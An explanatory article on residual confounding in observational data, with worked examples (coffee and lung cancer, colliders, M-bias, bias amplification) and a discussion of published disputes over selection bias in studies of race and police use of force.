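# Residual confounding and what AI systems can conclude from observational data

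## What does it take to read a cause from observational data?

Residual confounding is the bias that remains in an estimated causal effect after an analyst has adjusted for every available covariate. It arises in observational data, where nobody assigned the exposure (the supposed cause) at random. Hospital records, sales logs, surveys and most long-running health studies are observational. People who take a drug or drink a lot of coffee differ in many other ways from people who do not, and some of those differences also affect the outcome (the supposed effect). Analysts adjust for them through regression, matching, weighting or stratification, which compare exposed and unexposed people who have the same values of other recorded variables, the covariates. Adjustment removes bias from differences that were recorded accurately and modelled correctly. Bias from other differences stays in the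 estimate, usually without any visible sign.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Epidemiologists and economists have worked on this problem for decades. It now matters for AI too, because a research agent (an AI system that plans an analysis, runs the code and writes up the result with little or no human help) can run many adjusted analyses in an afternoon, but computing associations faster does not supply the assumptions.

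Coffee drinking, for example, is associated with lung cancer. Jabbari, Salari-Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies*, pooled 14 studies that followed people over time. Those who drank the most coffee had 1.28 times the lung cancer risk of those who drank the least (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.47). But coffee drinkers also smoke more. Among the 41,727 Japanese men in *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, 76.9% of those who drank five or more cups a day were current smokers, compared with 43.4% of those who drank none.

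### Potential outcomes and confounders

A hypothetical person, Anna, has two potential outcomes: $Y^1$, whether she gets lung cancer if she drinks coffee every day, and $Y^0$, whether she gets it if she drinks none. The causal effect of coffee on Anna is the difference between them. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, use these two outcomes to sort people into four types: those who would get the disease either way, those who would avoid it either way, those who would get it only with the exposure, and those who would get it only without. Nobody can find out which type Anna is, because only one of her two outcomes can be observed. Researchers therefore estimate the average effect over a population instead, $E(Y^1 - Y^0)$.

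Half of that average is also out of sight. A data set contains the cancer rate among drinkers ($A=1$) and among non-drinkers ($A=0$), and the difference between those rates has two parts:

$$E(Y\mid A=1)-E(Y\mid A=0)=\underbrace{E(Y^1-Y^0\mid A=1)}_{\text{effect among drinkers}}+\underbrace{E(Y^0\mid A=1)-E(Y^0\mid A=0)}_{\text{bias}}$$

The bias term is the extra cancer that the drinkers would have had without any coffee. (The equation presupposes that "drinking coffee" is one well-defined thing and that one person's coffee does not affect another person's cancer. Epidemiologists call these assumptions consistency and non-interference.)

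Smoking makes the bias term positive. It is a confounder, a common cause of exposure and outcome that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Suppose coffee is harmless, and the risk of lung cancer is 10% for smokers and 1% for non-smokers (invented figures). With the smoking rates of the Japanese men, the heaviest coffee drinkers would have a risk of 0.769 × 10% + 0.231 × 1% = 7.9%, and non-drinkers 0.434 × 10% + 0.566 × 1% = 4.9%. Coffee would appear to multiply the risk by 1.6.

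Adjustment undoes this. Among smokers, drinkers and non-drinkers both have a risk of 10%; among non-smokers, both have 1%. Writing $Z$ for the covariates, the analyst takes the difference within each group and averages over the population:

$$\sum_z P(Z=z)\,\bigl[E(Y\mid A=1,Z=z)-E(Y\mid A=0,Z=z)\bigr]$$

Here the answer is zero, as it should be.

### When adjustment is enough

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables an analyst assumes cause which others. In the coffee example, arrows run from smoking to coffee and from smoking to lung cancer, and the question is whether another runs from coffee to lung cancer. The route coffee ← smoking → lung cancer is a backdoor path, which is a path between exposure and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the exposure. It creates an association between coffee and lung cancer that is not an effect of coffee.

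A set of covariates is sufficient to control confounding if it meets the backdoor criterion. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the criterion as two conditions. No covariate in the set may be a descendant of the exposure (something the exposure causes, directly or through other variables), and the set must block every backdoor path. Adjusting for smoking blocks the path above. Adjusting for a consequence of coffee drinking, such as poor sleep, would violate the first condition, and adjusting for a collider, a variable caused by two others, can open a path that was blocked.

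If the diagram is right and the covariates meet the criterion, exposure is as good as random given the covariates. This condition is called unconfoundedness and is written $(Y^0,Y^1)\perp A\mid Z$. Among smokers, for example, coffee drinkers would then have had the same cancer rate without coffee as those who don't drink it. Experimenters randomise because assigning exposure by coin toss secures unconfoundedness without any covariates.

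Adjustment also needs positivity, meaning that people with every combination of covariate values have some chance of being exposed and some chance of being unexposed. If every heavy smoker in a cohort drank coffee, there would be no comparable non-drinkers, and a regression would fill the gap by extrapolating. Positivity is harder to satisfy with more covariates, because each one divides the population into smaller groups.

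The causal diagram has to come from a source other than the data. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, points out that analysts often don't know the full diagram, and proposes rules that still require causal knowledge, but only of which covariates cause the exposure and which cause the outcome.

### Three ways for confounding to remain

In the American cohort of *Coffee consumption and cancer risk in African Americans*, drinking regular or decaffeinated coffee was associated with significantly more lung cancer when the model adjusted only for age and sex. When the model also adjusted for smoking and body mass index, the association was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.726 for people drinking coffee twice a day or more). That fits the explanation that smoking, not coffee, raised the risk.

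In the pooled studies, adjusting for smoking did not visibly shrink the association. Jabbari and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.26 in the eight studies that had adjusted for smoking status and 1.19 in the six that had not. This comparison is weak, because the two groups of studies differ in country, period and much else, and one of the six had adjusted for cigarettes per day instead. The relative risk of 1.26 after adjustment could mean either that coffee does some harm or that the adjustment missed part of the effect of smoking. An earlier meta-analysis, from 2016, had found no significant association among non-smokers, which favours the smoking explanation. In the UK Biobank, a cohort of about half a million people, *Association of coffee and tea consumption with the risk of lung cancer* likewise reports an association that differs by smoking status, with the lowest risk at one or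 two cups a day.

A study that adjusts for smoking can still be confounded by smoking if it measures or models smoking inadequately. Igelström and colleagues attribute residual confounding to these two problems and to variables missing from the data.

Missing variables are the familiar source of residual confounding. Only one of the 14 coffee cohorts adjusted for second-hand smoke, for example. Routine health records have wider gaps. According to *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, they often have incomplete data, or none, on lifestyle, disease severity, whether patients took their medicine, over-the-counter drugs and socioeconomic circumstances.

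A badly measured covariate is harder to notice than a missing one, because it still appears in the regression output. For example, people misreport how much they smoke, and highest educational degree, used as a proxy for socioeconomic status, captures only part of it. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that researchers often write that they "controlled for" a variable when, for reasons like these, they did not.

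Even an accurately measured confounder can leave bias if the analysis models it too coarsely. Suppose that, in the invented example, light smokers have a 5% risk and heavy smokers 15%, and that heavy smokers make up 60% of the smokers who drink coffee but 40% of those who do not. An analyst who adjusts only for whether a person currently smokes then compares a risk of 11% with one of 9%, and finds that coffee multiplies the risk among smokers by 1.22. Coffee has no effect in this example, and every smoker was recorded correctly, but the analysis did not separate light smokers from heavy ones. Only two of the 14 cohorts adjusted for pack-years, a measure of lifetime dose.

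Cutting a continuous covariate into categories always causes a loss of this kind, unless risk jumps at exactly the cut points. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* treats categorization as an extreme form of measurement error. It gives the correlation between a normally distributed variable and its two-category version as $h/\sqrt{pq}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of people on either side of the cut and $h$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. For a cut at the median, the correlation is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80. Its square is 0.64, so the split discards roughly a third of the variance. A cut that separates the top tenth from the rest discards about two thirds.

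Liang, Zhao and Lee (2014), in *An Investigation of the Significance of Residual Confounding Effect*, simulated how residual confounding affects a study that has data on every confounder. They generated 100 mutually correlated variables for 50,000 people and let a disease occur when certain combinations of variables all exceeded their thresholds. The exposure was not in any of these combinations, so it had no effect on the disease. They ran the usual regression with every real cause of the disease included, but split each cause into two categories at a single value, since real analysts rarely know the true thresholds. The exposure was statistically significant in 386 of 500 runs, or 77%. When the regression included only some of the real causes, plus some irrelevant variables, the figure was 97%.

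Those percentages depend on the sample size, since with 50,000 people even a small bias passes a significance test. The biases were modest, with a median among the significant runs equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.2. In the run that Liang and colleagues describe in detail, the unadjusted risk ratio was 4.4 and the adjusted odds ratio was 1.31, so adjustment removed most of the confounding. But an odds ratio of 1.2 or 1.3 is the size of many published findings, including the one for coffee.

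### Why the data cannot test the assumption

Analysts cannot check unconfoundedness from the same data, because it is an assumption about how coffee drinkers would have fared without coffee, which the data set doesn't record. They can check whether drinkers and non-drinkers have similar ages and incomes after matching, but this covers only the recorded variables.

A small linear model makes the point exact. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, use one with an unobserved common cause $Z$, an exposure $X$ and an outcome $Y$, all normally distributed with variance 1:

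$$X=aZ+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=bX+cZ+\varepsilon_Y$$

The causal effect is $b$. The correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $b+ac$, where $ac$ comes from the common cause. Suppose an analyst finds a correlation of 0.3. Each row of this table is a complete causal model that produces that correlation.

| Causal model | $a$ | $c$ | True effect $b$ | Correlation $b+ac$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
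| Confounding, no effect | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Stronger confounding, opposite effect | 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The joint distribution of two normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1 depends only on their correlation, so all three models generate the same data. No plot, test or diagnostic applied to $X$ and $Y$ can tell the models apart, at any sample size. Yet more exposure raises the outcome in one model, has no effect in another, and lowers it in the third.

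These three explanations are only examples. Robins and colleagues prove that for any imperfect correlation and any effect size, some set of coefficients produces that effect and a correlation arbitrarily close to the given one. The same three explanations remain possible if 0.3 is the association left after adjusting for twenty covariates and $Z$ is a common cause that those covariates do not capture. A twenty-first covariate helps if it captures $Z$, but whether it does is again a causal question.

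Igelström and colleagues write that such identifying assumptions typically cannot be fully tested statistically. Researchers have to justify them from theory or from other evidence about how the data arose. An analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to compute how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change a conclusion.

### What the data establish with no assumption

Even without unconfoundedness, observational data rule out some answers, and the economist Charles Manski worked out which. Suppose that half of the patients take a treatment. Of those who take it, 60% recover, and of those who don't, 40% recover. The naive estimate of the effect is the difference between these rates, +0.2.

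If everybody had taken the treatment, the half who did take it would contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the recovery rate. We don't know how many of the other half would have recovered, so they could contribute anything from 0 (none) to 0.5 (all), and the overall rate would be between 0.3 and 0.8. If nobody had taken it, the untreated half would contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and by the same reasoning the rate would be between 0.2 and 0.7. The effect of the treatment is therefore between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

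Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to +1, so the data have halved the range. They can't narrow it further on their own, because the no-assumption bounds for a yes-or-no outcome always have a width of exactly 1. These bounds also always include zero, so observational data can never rule out that a treatment does nothing unless we add some further assumption. A larger sample makes the 60% and the 40% more precise, and with them the endpoints, but it doesn't bring the endpoints closer together. The gap between them comes from the outcomes patients would have had under the option they didn't receive, and the share of outcomes missing in this way doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

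The extremes look far-fetched, since they require all the untreated patients to respond in the least convenient way. But milder assumptions can still give the effect the opposite sign from the association. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug whose takers have a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than non-takers. Survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did, so on average the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points. In this example, most of the patients who received the drug were ones it could help.

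### Two general results

These examples are instances of a more general problem. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions: what one sees (how common is lung cancer among coffee drinkers?), what would follow from an action (how common would it be if everybody drank coffee?) and what would have happened in particular cases (would this patient have stayed healthy without coffee?). A full specification of how the world generates the data has an equation for each variable and a distribution for the background factors. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every such specification, answers at one level do not determine the answers at the level above. Here "almost every" means that if one draws a specification at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception is zero.

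Whatever the true mechanism, another one exists that generates identical observational data but implies a different result for some intervention, so observational data alone can never settle every question about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that this does not make causal inference impossible. Given a causal diagram, an analyst can often compute an effect from observational data, for example by using the backdoor criterion. The theorem establishes that the diagram, or something that serves the same purpose, is logically necessary, which is the point of the old slogan "no causes in, no causes out".

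More data and computing power do not remove this limit on what can be learned from observational data. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that, for one constructed family of models, the information still missing about interventions grows with the square of $n$, the family's size parameter, even with unlimited observational data. The paper concludes that, in the worst case, training an AI system to predict observational data need not give it any competence about interventions.

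A research programme associated with Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines assumes less than a whole diagram. It relies on faithfulness, the assumption that when two variables are independent, the reason is a missing arrow and not two influences that happen to cancel. Given faithfulness, some causal conclusions follow from observational data even with hidden confounders. For example, if three variables $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ occur in that order, are all associated with one another, and the only independence is between $X$ and $Z$ once $Y$ is held fixed, then $Y$ causes $Z$. With only two variables, independence still implies no effect, but an association, such as the one between coffee and cancer, leads the procedure to return "no conclusion".

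Robins and colleagues asked how far one can trust such procedures with a finite sample. For any fixed state of the world, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero as the sample grows, which statisticians call pointwise consistency. An analyst would like uniform consistency, which means that a single sample size keeps the error rate below, say, 5% whatever the state of the world. Robins and colleagues proved that no test of a causal effect is uniformly consistent when hidden confounders are possible.

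The linear model above shows why. With $b=0.72$, $a=0.9$ and $c=-0.8$, the correlation is exactly zero although the effect is large. Faithfulness excludes this exact cancellation but not $c=-0.79$, which gives a correlation of 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero with a sample of a thousand. A much larger sample could be enough, but some value of $c$ even closer to −0.8 would require a larger one still. The result holds for linear models however many other variables the researchers measure. It does not hold for a randomised experiment, because randomisation removes the arrow from $Z$ to $X$ and the effect becomes a simple difference in rates.

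It is debatable how serious this problem is. The cases that cause it become rarer as the sample grows, and a Bayesian who gives a fixed, non-zero probability to the absence of confounding will still converge on the truth when exposure and outcome are independent. If that probability is very small relative to the sample size, the Bayesian test is also inconclusive. Zhang (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, showed that stronger versions of faithfulness restore uniform consistency when the order of events is unknown. That guarantee depends on the stronger assumption, which again comes from outside the data.

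### What machine-learning estimators repair

Newer estimators use machine learning for part of the work. Double machine learning trains one flexible model to predict the exposure from the covariates and another to predict the outcome from them. It subtracts each prediction from the actual value and relates the remaining differences in the outcome to those in the exposure, using separate parts of the data for training and estimation. Causal forests grow many decision trees that divide people into groups with different effects, so an analyst can study whom a treatment works for as well as whether it works on average.

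Both methods address bad modelling. They don't require the analyst to assume that risk rises in a straight line with cigarettes per day, or that age and smoking act separately. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, a flexible learner could probably have removed much of the bias if it had the original uncut variables, but not if it had only the two-category versions, which discard the differences within each category. Robins and colleagues point out that when measured confounders are continuous or take many values, uniformly consistent tests do not exist without some assumption about how smoothly risk varies with those confounders, even if every confounder is recorded. Machine-learning estimators need assumptions of this sort to work.

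Data-adaptive methods still have to assume unconfoundedness. *Generalized framework for identifying meaningful heterogenous treatment effects in observational studies*, which presents one such method, begins by assuming it, together with positivity, consistency, no measurement error and no selection bias. The learner models how the covariates relate to the other variables, so the model omits any common cause that is not among the covariates.

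For example, if double machine learning is given a million records from any of the three models with a correlation of 0.3, along with a hundred covariates unrelated to $Z$, it will return an effect of about 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.298 to 0.302. That estimate is correct if there is no confounding. If the true effect is −0.3, the estimate is wrong but the interval is just as narrow. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls such estimates "precisely inaccurate".

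## Which covariates make an estimate worse?

Adjustment can add bias as well as remove it. Adjusting for the wrong covariate may create an association between unrelated variables or hide a real effect, and the regression output does not show whether the covariate is a confounder.

### Colliders

Suppose half of a town's teenagers are good at maths, half are good at football, and the two talents are independent. A school admits everyone who has at least one of them. Of every 100 teenagers, 25 have both talents, 25 have only maths, 25 have only football and 25 have neither, so the school admits 75. Of its 50 good mathematicians, 25 are also good at football, the same 50% as in the town. All 25 pupils who are bad at maths are good at football, because they could not have got in otherwise. A researcher who surveys only this school will find that good mathematicians are less likely to be good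 at football, although neither talent affects the other.

Admission is a collider, because talent at maths and talent at football both cause it. If we know that a pupil got in and is bad at maths, they must have got in for football. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) gives the example of a lawn with a sprinkler on a timer. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but someone who sees wet grass on a sunny day will conclude that the sprinkler has been running. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's paradox. A larger sample from the same school would only make the estimate of the false association more precise.

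Adjusting for a collider in a regression does the same damage as selecting on it. Let $X$, $Y$ and a noise term $\varepsilon$ be independent, each with variance 1, and let $C=X+Y+\varepsilon$. Since $X$ has no effect on $Y$, a regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone correctly gives 0. If the analyst adds $C$, the coefficient of $X$ becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)\,\mathrm{Var}(C)-\mathrm{Cov}(Y,C)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,C)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(C)-\mathrm{Cov}(X,C)^2}=\frac{0\cdot 3-1\cdot 1}{1\cdot 3-1^2}=-0.5$$

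The −0.5 arises because $C-X=Y+\varepsilon$. Half the variance of this sum comes from $Y$, so the best linear prediction of $Y$ is $0.5(C-X)$. With $C$ held fixed, each extra unit of $X$ lowers the prediction by half a unit. The regression with $C$ explains half the variance of $Y$, while the regression without it explains none, so an analyst who chooses the model with the better fit will wrongly include $C$.

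### Consequences of the exposure

A mediator is a variable through which the exposure affects the outcome. Suppose a firm randomly assigns its staff different amounts of training $X$. Training and ambition $U$ both raise a person's job level, $M=X+U+\varepsilon$, and pay depends on job level and ambition, $Y=M+U$. The variables $X$, $U$ and $\varepsilon$ are again independent with variance 1. One unit of training raises job level by one unit, which raises pay by one unit, so the effect of training on pay is 1.

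An analyst who adjusts for job level compares people at the same level, which removes the only route by which training affects pay. The training coefficient is then −0.5 rather than 0, because job level is also a collider of training and ambition. Among people at the same level, those with more training have less ambition on average, and less ambition means lower pay. Randomising training does not prevent this bias, because it enters when the analyst adjusts. To estimate the direct effect, the part that bypasses the mediator, researchers must also adjust for the common causes of mediator and outcome. Here, the coefficient would have been 0 if the firm had recorded ambition and the analyst had included it.

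Mediators are also one reason a single regression rarely gives the causal effect of every variable in it. Papers often print all the coefficients, usually in their second table, and readers take each one as an effect. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the Table 2 fallacy in 2013. In a regression of lung cancer on coffee and smoking, the coffee coefficient estimates the whole effect of coffee if smoking is the only confounder. But smoking affects coffee drinking, so coffee is a mediator for smoking, and the smoking coefficient leaves out any harm that smoking does through coffee. The effect of smoking may also have its own confounders, such as occupation, which an analyst interested only in coffee had no need to include.

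Critics raised this objection to the OpenSAFELY study of COVID-19 deaths, which the French government used to define at-risk groups of workers. The researchers replied that they had made no causal claims.

### Race and police use of force

Sometimes the selection happens before the analyst receives the data. A dispute about racial bias in American policing centres on this possibility.

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2016) uses about five million records of police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. In these stops, police were more than 50% more likely to use force on Black and Hispanic people than on white people. After Fryer accounted for 125 variables describing the person, the encounter and the precinct, the odds ratio was 1.18 for Black people and 1.12 for Hispanic people. He also compared police shootings in Houston with a random sample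 of arrests there in which lethal force was more likely to be justified, such as arrests for assaulting an officer or resisting arrest. Officers were 27.4% less likely to shoot at Black suspects than at suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Fryer stated that his results were conditional on an interaction with the police, and that bias in whom officers interact with is hard to assess. He wrote that the racial differences in stops look large if officers stop people for no particular reason, but that the evidence of bias is very small if they are trying to prevent violent crime. The Houston comparison has a similar weakness, because if officers are quicker to arrest Black suspects for resisting, the comparison group contains more Black suspects in mild encounters, which makes the shooting rate for Black suspects look lower than it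 should.

A 2019 paper by David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had a more basic problem. They identified the officers behind the fatal police shootings of 2015 and, after adjusting for each county's demographics and crime rates, found no relationship between the officer's race and the race of the person shot. They concluded that white officers were not more likely than others to shoot minority civilians.

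In January 2020 Knox and Mummolo, in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, pointed out that the data could not support this conclusion, because every case in them was a shooting. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{shot}\mid\text{Black})=\frac{P(\text{Black}\mid\text{shot})\,P(\text{shot})}{P(\text{Black})}$$

where each probability refers to the encounters of one group of officers. Johnson and colleagues had estimated only the first term on the right. The denominator, the share of encounters that involve Black civilians, was missing. Invented figures show how much it matters:

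| Officers | Black civilians met | Black civilians shot | White civilians met | White civilians shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 4 | 9,000 | 6 |
| Black | 6,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 6 |

In both groups of officers, 40% of the people they shot are Black. Yet the white officers are six times as likely to shoot a Black civilian they meet as a white one, while the Black officers are less than half as likely to shoot a Black civilian they meet as a white one. A dataset of shootings contains only the two "shot" columns, and adding county crime rates to the regression doesn't supply the other two columns.

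Johnson and Cesario issued a correction and then, in July 2020, asked the journal to retract the paper. In their *Statement on the retraction*, Cesario and Johnson (2020) maintained that their data and method were valid for the question they had tested, but wrote that they had been "careless when describing the inferences that could be made". Commentators had cited the paper as evidence about the probability of being shot, though it had no bearing on that probability. The statement's first version named one of these commentators, Heather Mac Donald, and some readers inferred that the retraction was politically motivated. According to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020), Cesario and Johnson then amended the statement to deny that political pressure or the views of people citing the work had influenced their decision.

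The statement also explains why studies with a denominator disagree. Police shoot Black Americans more often than their share of the population would predict, but mostly not more often than proxies for their share of violent crime would predict. These comparisons answer different questions. The second is also a problem if the proxy is arrests and race influences whom police arrest, because adjusting for arrests then means adjusting for a consequence of the exposure. *Racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings* (Neil, Bushway and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the gap relative to population share varies about tenfold between states.

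Counting only deaths introduces further selection. In *Factors associated with police shooting mortality*, Nix and Shjarback (2021) used data from four states and found that 45% of the people police shot and injured survived. They also found that the gap between Black and white people was wider among survivors than among the dead.

Fryer's stop records include encounters without force, but they cover only encounters in which an officer stopped someone. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this selection biases the results even if the analyst has data on every confounder. In their diagram, race affects whether an officer stops a person, and the officer's suspicion affects both the stop and the use of force. The stop is therefore both a mediator and a collider, like job level in the training example.

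Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 are committing a serious offence. Officers stop all of these and use force on 20%. Among the other 900 in each group, they stop 100 Black civilians and no white ones, and use force on 2% of those they stop. The records then contain 100 white civilians, of whom 20 experienced force (20%), and 200 Black civilians, of whom 22 did (11%). Two Black civilians experienced force that white civilians in their place would have escaped, yet the recorded rates suggest bias against white people.

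Adjusting for the seriousness of the offence would not reveal those two cases, because the rates of force are equal for serious offences and the records contain no white civilians stopped for minor ones. Knox and colleagues derive a correction that uses $\rho$, the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Under their assumptions, the effect of race among stopped minority civilians is the raw difference plus $\rho$ times the rate of force in white stops. Here $\rho$ is 0.5, so the effect is (0.11 − 0.20) + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.01, or two people in 200.

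In the New York data, the usual method implies that about 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have happened to white civilians. With the correction, Knox and colleagues put the figure at 39%. That estimate depends on $\rho$, which could be anywhere from 0 to just under 1 based on the stop records alone. Knox and colleagues took a value of about a third from two earlier studies, which were also observational. One compared stops with earlier arrests in each racial group, and the other compared how often stops of Black and white people turned up evidence of a crime. In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they report that a coding error had set $\rho$ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some estimates for Black civilians, without affecting the conclusions.

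The correction also requires that officers never stop a white person they would not have stopped if that person were Black, and that race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances. Knox and colleagues do not claim that the second condition holds, but they argue that the selection problem would remain even if it did. They propose recording the cars that police do not stop with traffic cameras, which would supply the missing denominator.

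Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that selection of this kind need not ruin a study if researchers define the effect carefully and pay attention to the order of events. In their example, a prosecutor reads a police report on an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. The arrest comes after the officer has perceived the person's race but before the prosecutor has. An analyst who wants only the effect of the prosecutor's perception can therefore treat the arrest and the report as preceding the exposure. The analysis requires that there be no unmeasured confounding among the people arrested, a condition they call subset ignorability. This condition holds if the analyst has data on everything that influenced the charging decision.

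Gaebler and colleagues simulated 25 combinations of bias among officers and prosecutors. When the analysis included race, criminal history and the officer's report, it estimated the prosecutors' bias accurately however biased the arrests were. When it left out the report, it underestimated the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time. In data on 25,918 real felony arrests in one county, they found that the adjusted charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people than for similar white people (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +0.2). This suggests little bias in charging if no important factor is missing, but it does not measure bias in the arrests or in what officers wrote.

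The reply works for prosecutors but not for the stop records. Gaebler and colleagues concede that police use of force is a hard case, because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is difficult to imagine that officer's perception of the person's race changing in between. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which effect to estimate. In the invented example, officers who have stopped someone for a serious offence treat Black and white people alike, so the effect at that stage is zero, but the effect over the whole encounter is not. A report that gives either number without saying which stage it covers will mislead readers.

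### Covariates recorded before the exposure

Adjusting for consequences of the exposure can make an estimate worse, but so can adjusting for some covariates recorded before it. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum recommend adjusting for roughly everything recorded before the exposure, arguing that each additional covariate makes unconfoundedness more plausible and brings the study closer to a randomised experiment.

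Judea Pearl objected with an example about smoking and lung cancer in which the covariate is seat-belt use. In his example, a person's attitude to social norms affects smoking and seat-belt use, while a separate attitude to health and safety affects seat-belt use and lung cancer. Seat-belt use is then a collider, even though people formed the habit before they smoked. It blocks the path between smoking and cancer that runs through the two attitudes, but adjusting for it opens that path and biases the estimate. This is called M-bias because the causal diagram is shaped like the letter M.

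Ding and Miratrix calculated how large M-bias is in linear models in which every variable has variance 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the effects of the first attitude on smoking and on seat-belt use, and $c$ and $d$ the effects of the second on seat-belt use and on cancer. If smoking had no effect on cancer, the adjusted estimate would be

$$-\frac{abcd}{1-(ab)^2}$$

With all four effects at 0.3, M-bias is only −0.008, because it is a product of four modest numbers. If smoking directly affected the collider, the chain would have three links instead of four, and the bias would be about −0.03 with the same effect sizes. M-bias becomes serious only when the links are very strong. With all four at 0.7, close to the maximum the model allows, the bias is −0.32.

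The two attitudes are also unlikely to be independent, since income and upbringing affect both. If their correlation and the four effects are all 0.2, adjusting for seat-belt use reduces the bias by about 29%. If the covariate is a confounder as well as a collider, and all effects are 0.2, adjustment changes the bias from 0.056 to −0.0017. Ding and Miratrix examined several M-structures from the literature and found plausible extra arrows in each. They conclude that adjusting for all pre-exposure covariates is reasonable in linear systems, except in extreme cases.

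Their case on M-bias is persuasive. They also report that, in the version with confounding, adjustment gives the smaller bias for 71% to 75% of the possible coefficient values. But that percentage is a share of a mathematical space in which they set many of the effects equal, so it is weak evidence of how often adjustment helps in practice.

A covariate that affects only the exposure is a better reason for caution. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Suppose that a gene explains 49% of the variation in coffee drinking and has no other connection with lung cancer. Smoking, which nobody recorded, explains another 9%, and unrelated factors explain the remaining 42%. In standardised units, smoking has an effect of 0.3 on coffee and 0.3 on cancer, so the confounding bias is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adjusting for the gene means comparing people with the same version of it, which removes 49%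 of the variation in coffee. Smoking now accounts for 9 of the remaining 51 parts, or 18%, and has become a stronger confounder than before. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, give the general formula:

$$\text{bias after adjustment}=\frac{\text{bias before adjustment}}{1-\text{share of exposure variance the instrument explains}}$$

When the analyst adjusts for the gene but not for smoking, the bias is 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18, an increase known as bias amplification. If the analyst had also adjusted for smoking, there would have been no bias to amplify, and including the gene would only have made the estimate less precise.

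Adjusting for a real confounder can amplify the remaining bias too. Suppose that a recorded confounder explains 81% of the variance in the exposure and accounts for 81% of the total bias, while an unrecorded, unrelated confounder accounts for the other 19% of the bias. Adjustment removes the 81% and multiplies the 19% by 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, which leaves as much bias as at the start. Biases can also offset each other. If a recorded confounder adds 0.10 to an estimate and an unrecorded one subtracts 0.08, the unadjusted estimate is off by only 0.02, and adjusting for the recorded one leaves an error of at least 0.08. Steiner and Kim conclude that balancing a large set of observed covariates does not guarantee less bias overall.

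### Rules for choosing covariates

VanderWeele proposes a compromise between adjusting for everything and adjusting only for known confounders. He starts from the disjunctive cause criterion, which he developed with Ilya Shpitser. Under this criterion, a researcher adjusts for every covariate that precedes the exposure and causes the exposure, the outcome or both. If some set of the recorded covariates is sufficient to control confounding, the set chosen this way is sufficient too. VanderWeele amends the criterion by leaving out known instruments and including proxies for unmeasured common causes.

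The rules' recommendations depend on the causal facts the analyst assumes. Seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor lung cancer, so the basic rule leaves it out. But if a cautious temperament makes people both less likely to smoke and less likely to get cancer for other reasons, seat-belt use is a proxy for a common cause, and the second amendment adds it back. The gene in the coffee example is an instrument only if it has no other route to cancer, which the analyst has to know from biology. The guarantee doesn't apply if no recorded set is sufficient, which is when residual confounding arises.

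Statistical association alone is a poor basis for choosing covariates. A procedure that keeps whatever predicts the exposure will tend to keep instruments, and one that keeps whatever predicts the outcome will tend to keep mediators and colliders. Dropping covariates that do not predict the outcome is no safer. Yu and colleagues quote a study that ruled out confounding by most of its patients' social and economic differences because these had no significant association with the outcome, drug resistance. However, a confounder can bias an estimate even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose a confounder raises the exposure by 0.5 and directly lowers the outcome by 0.2, while the exposure raises the outcome by 0.4. The confounder's two influences on the outcome cancel (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0), but leaving it out changes the estimated effect of the exposure from 0.4 to 0.3.

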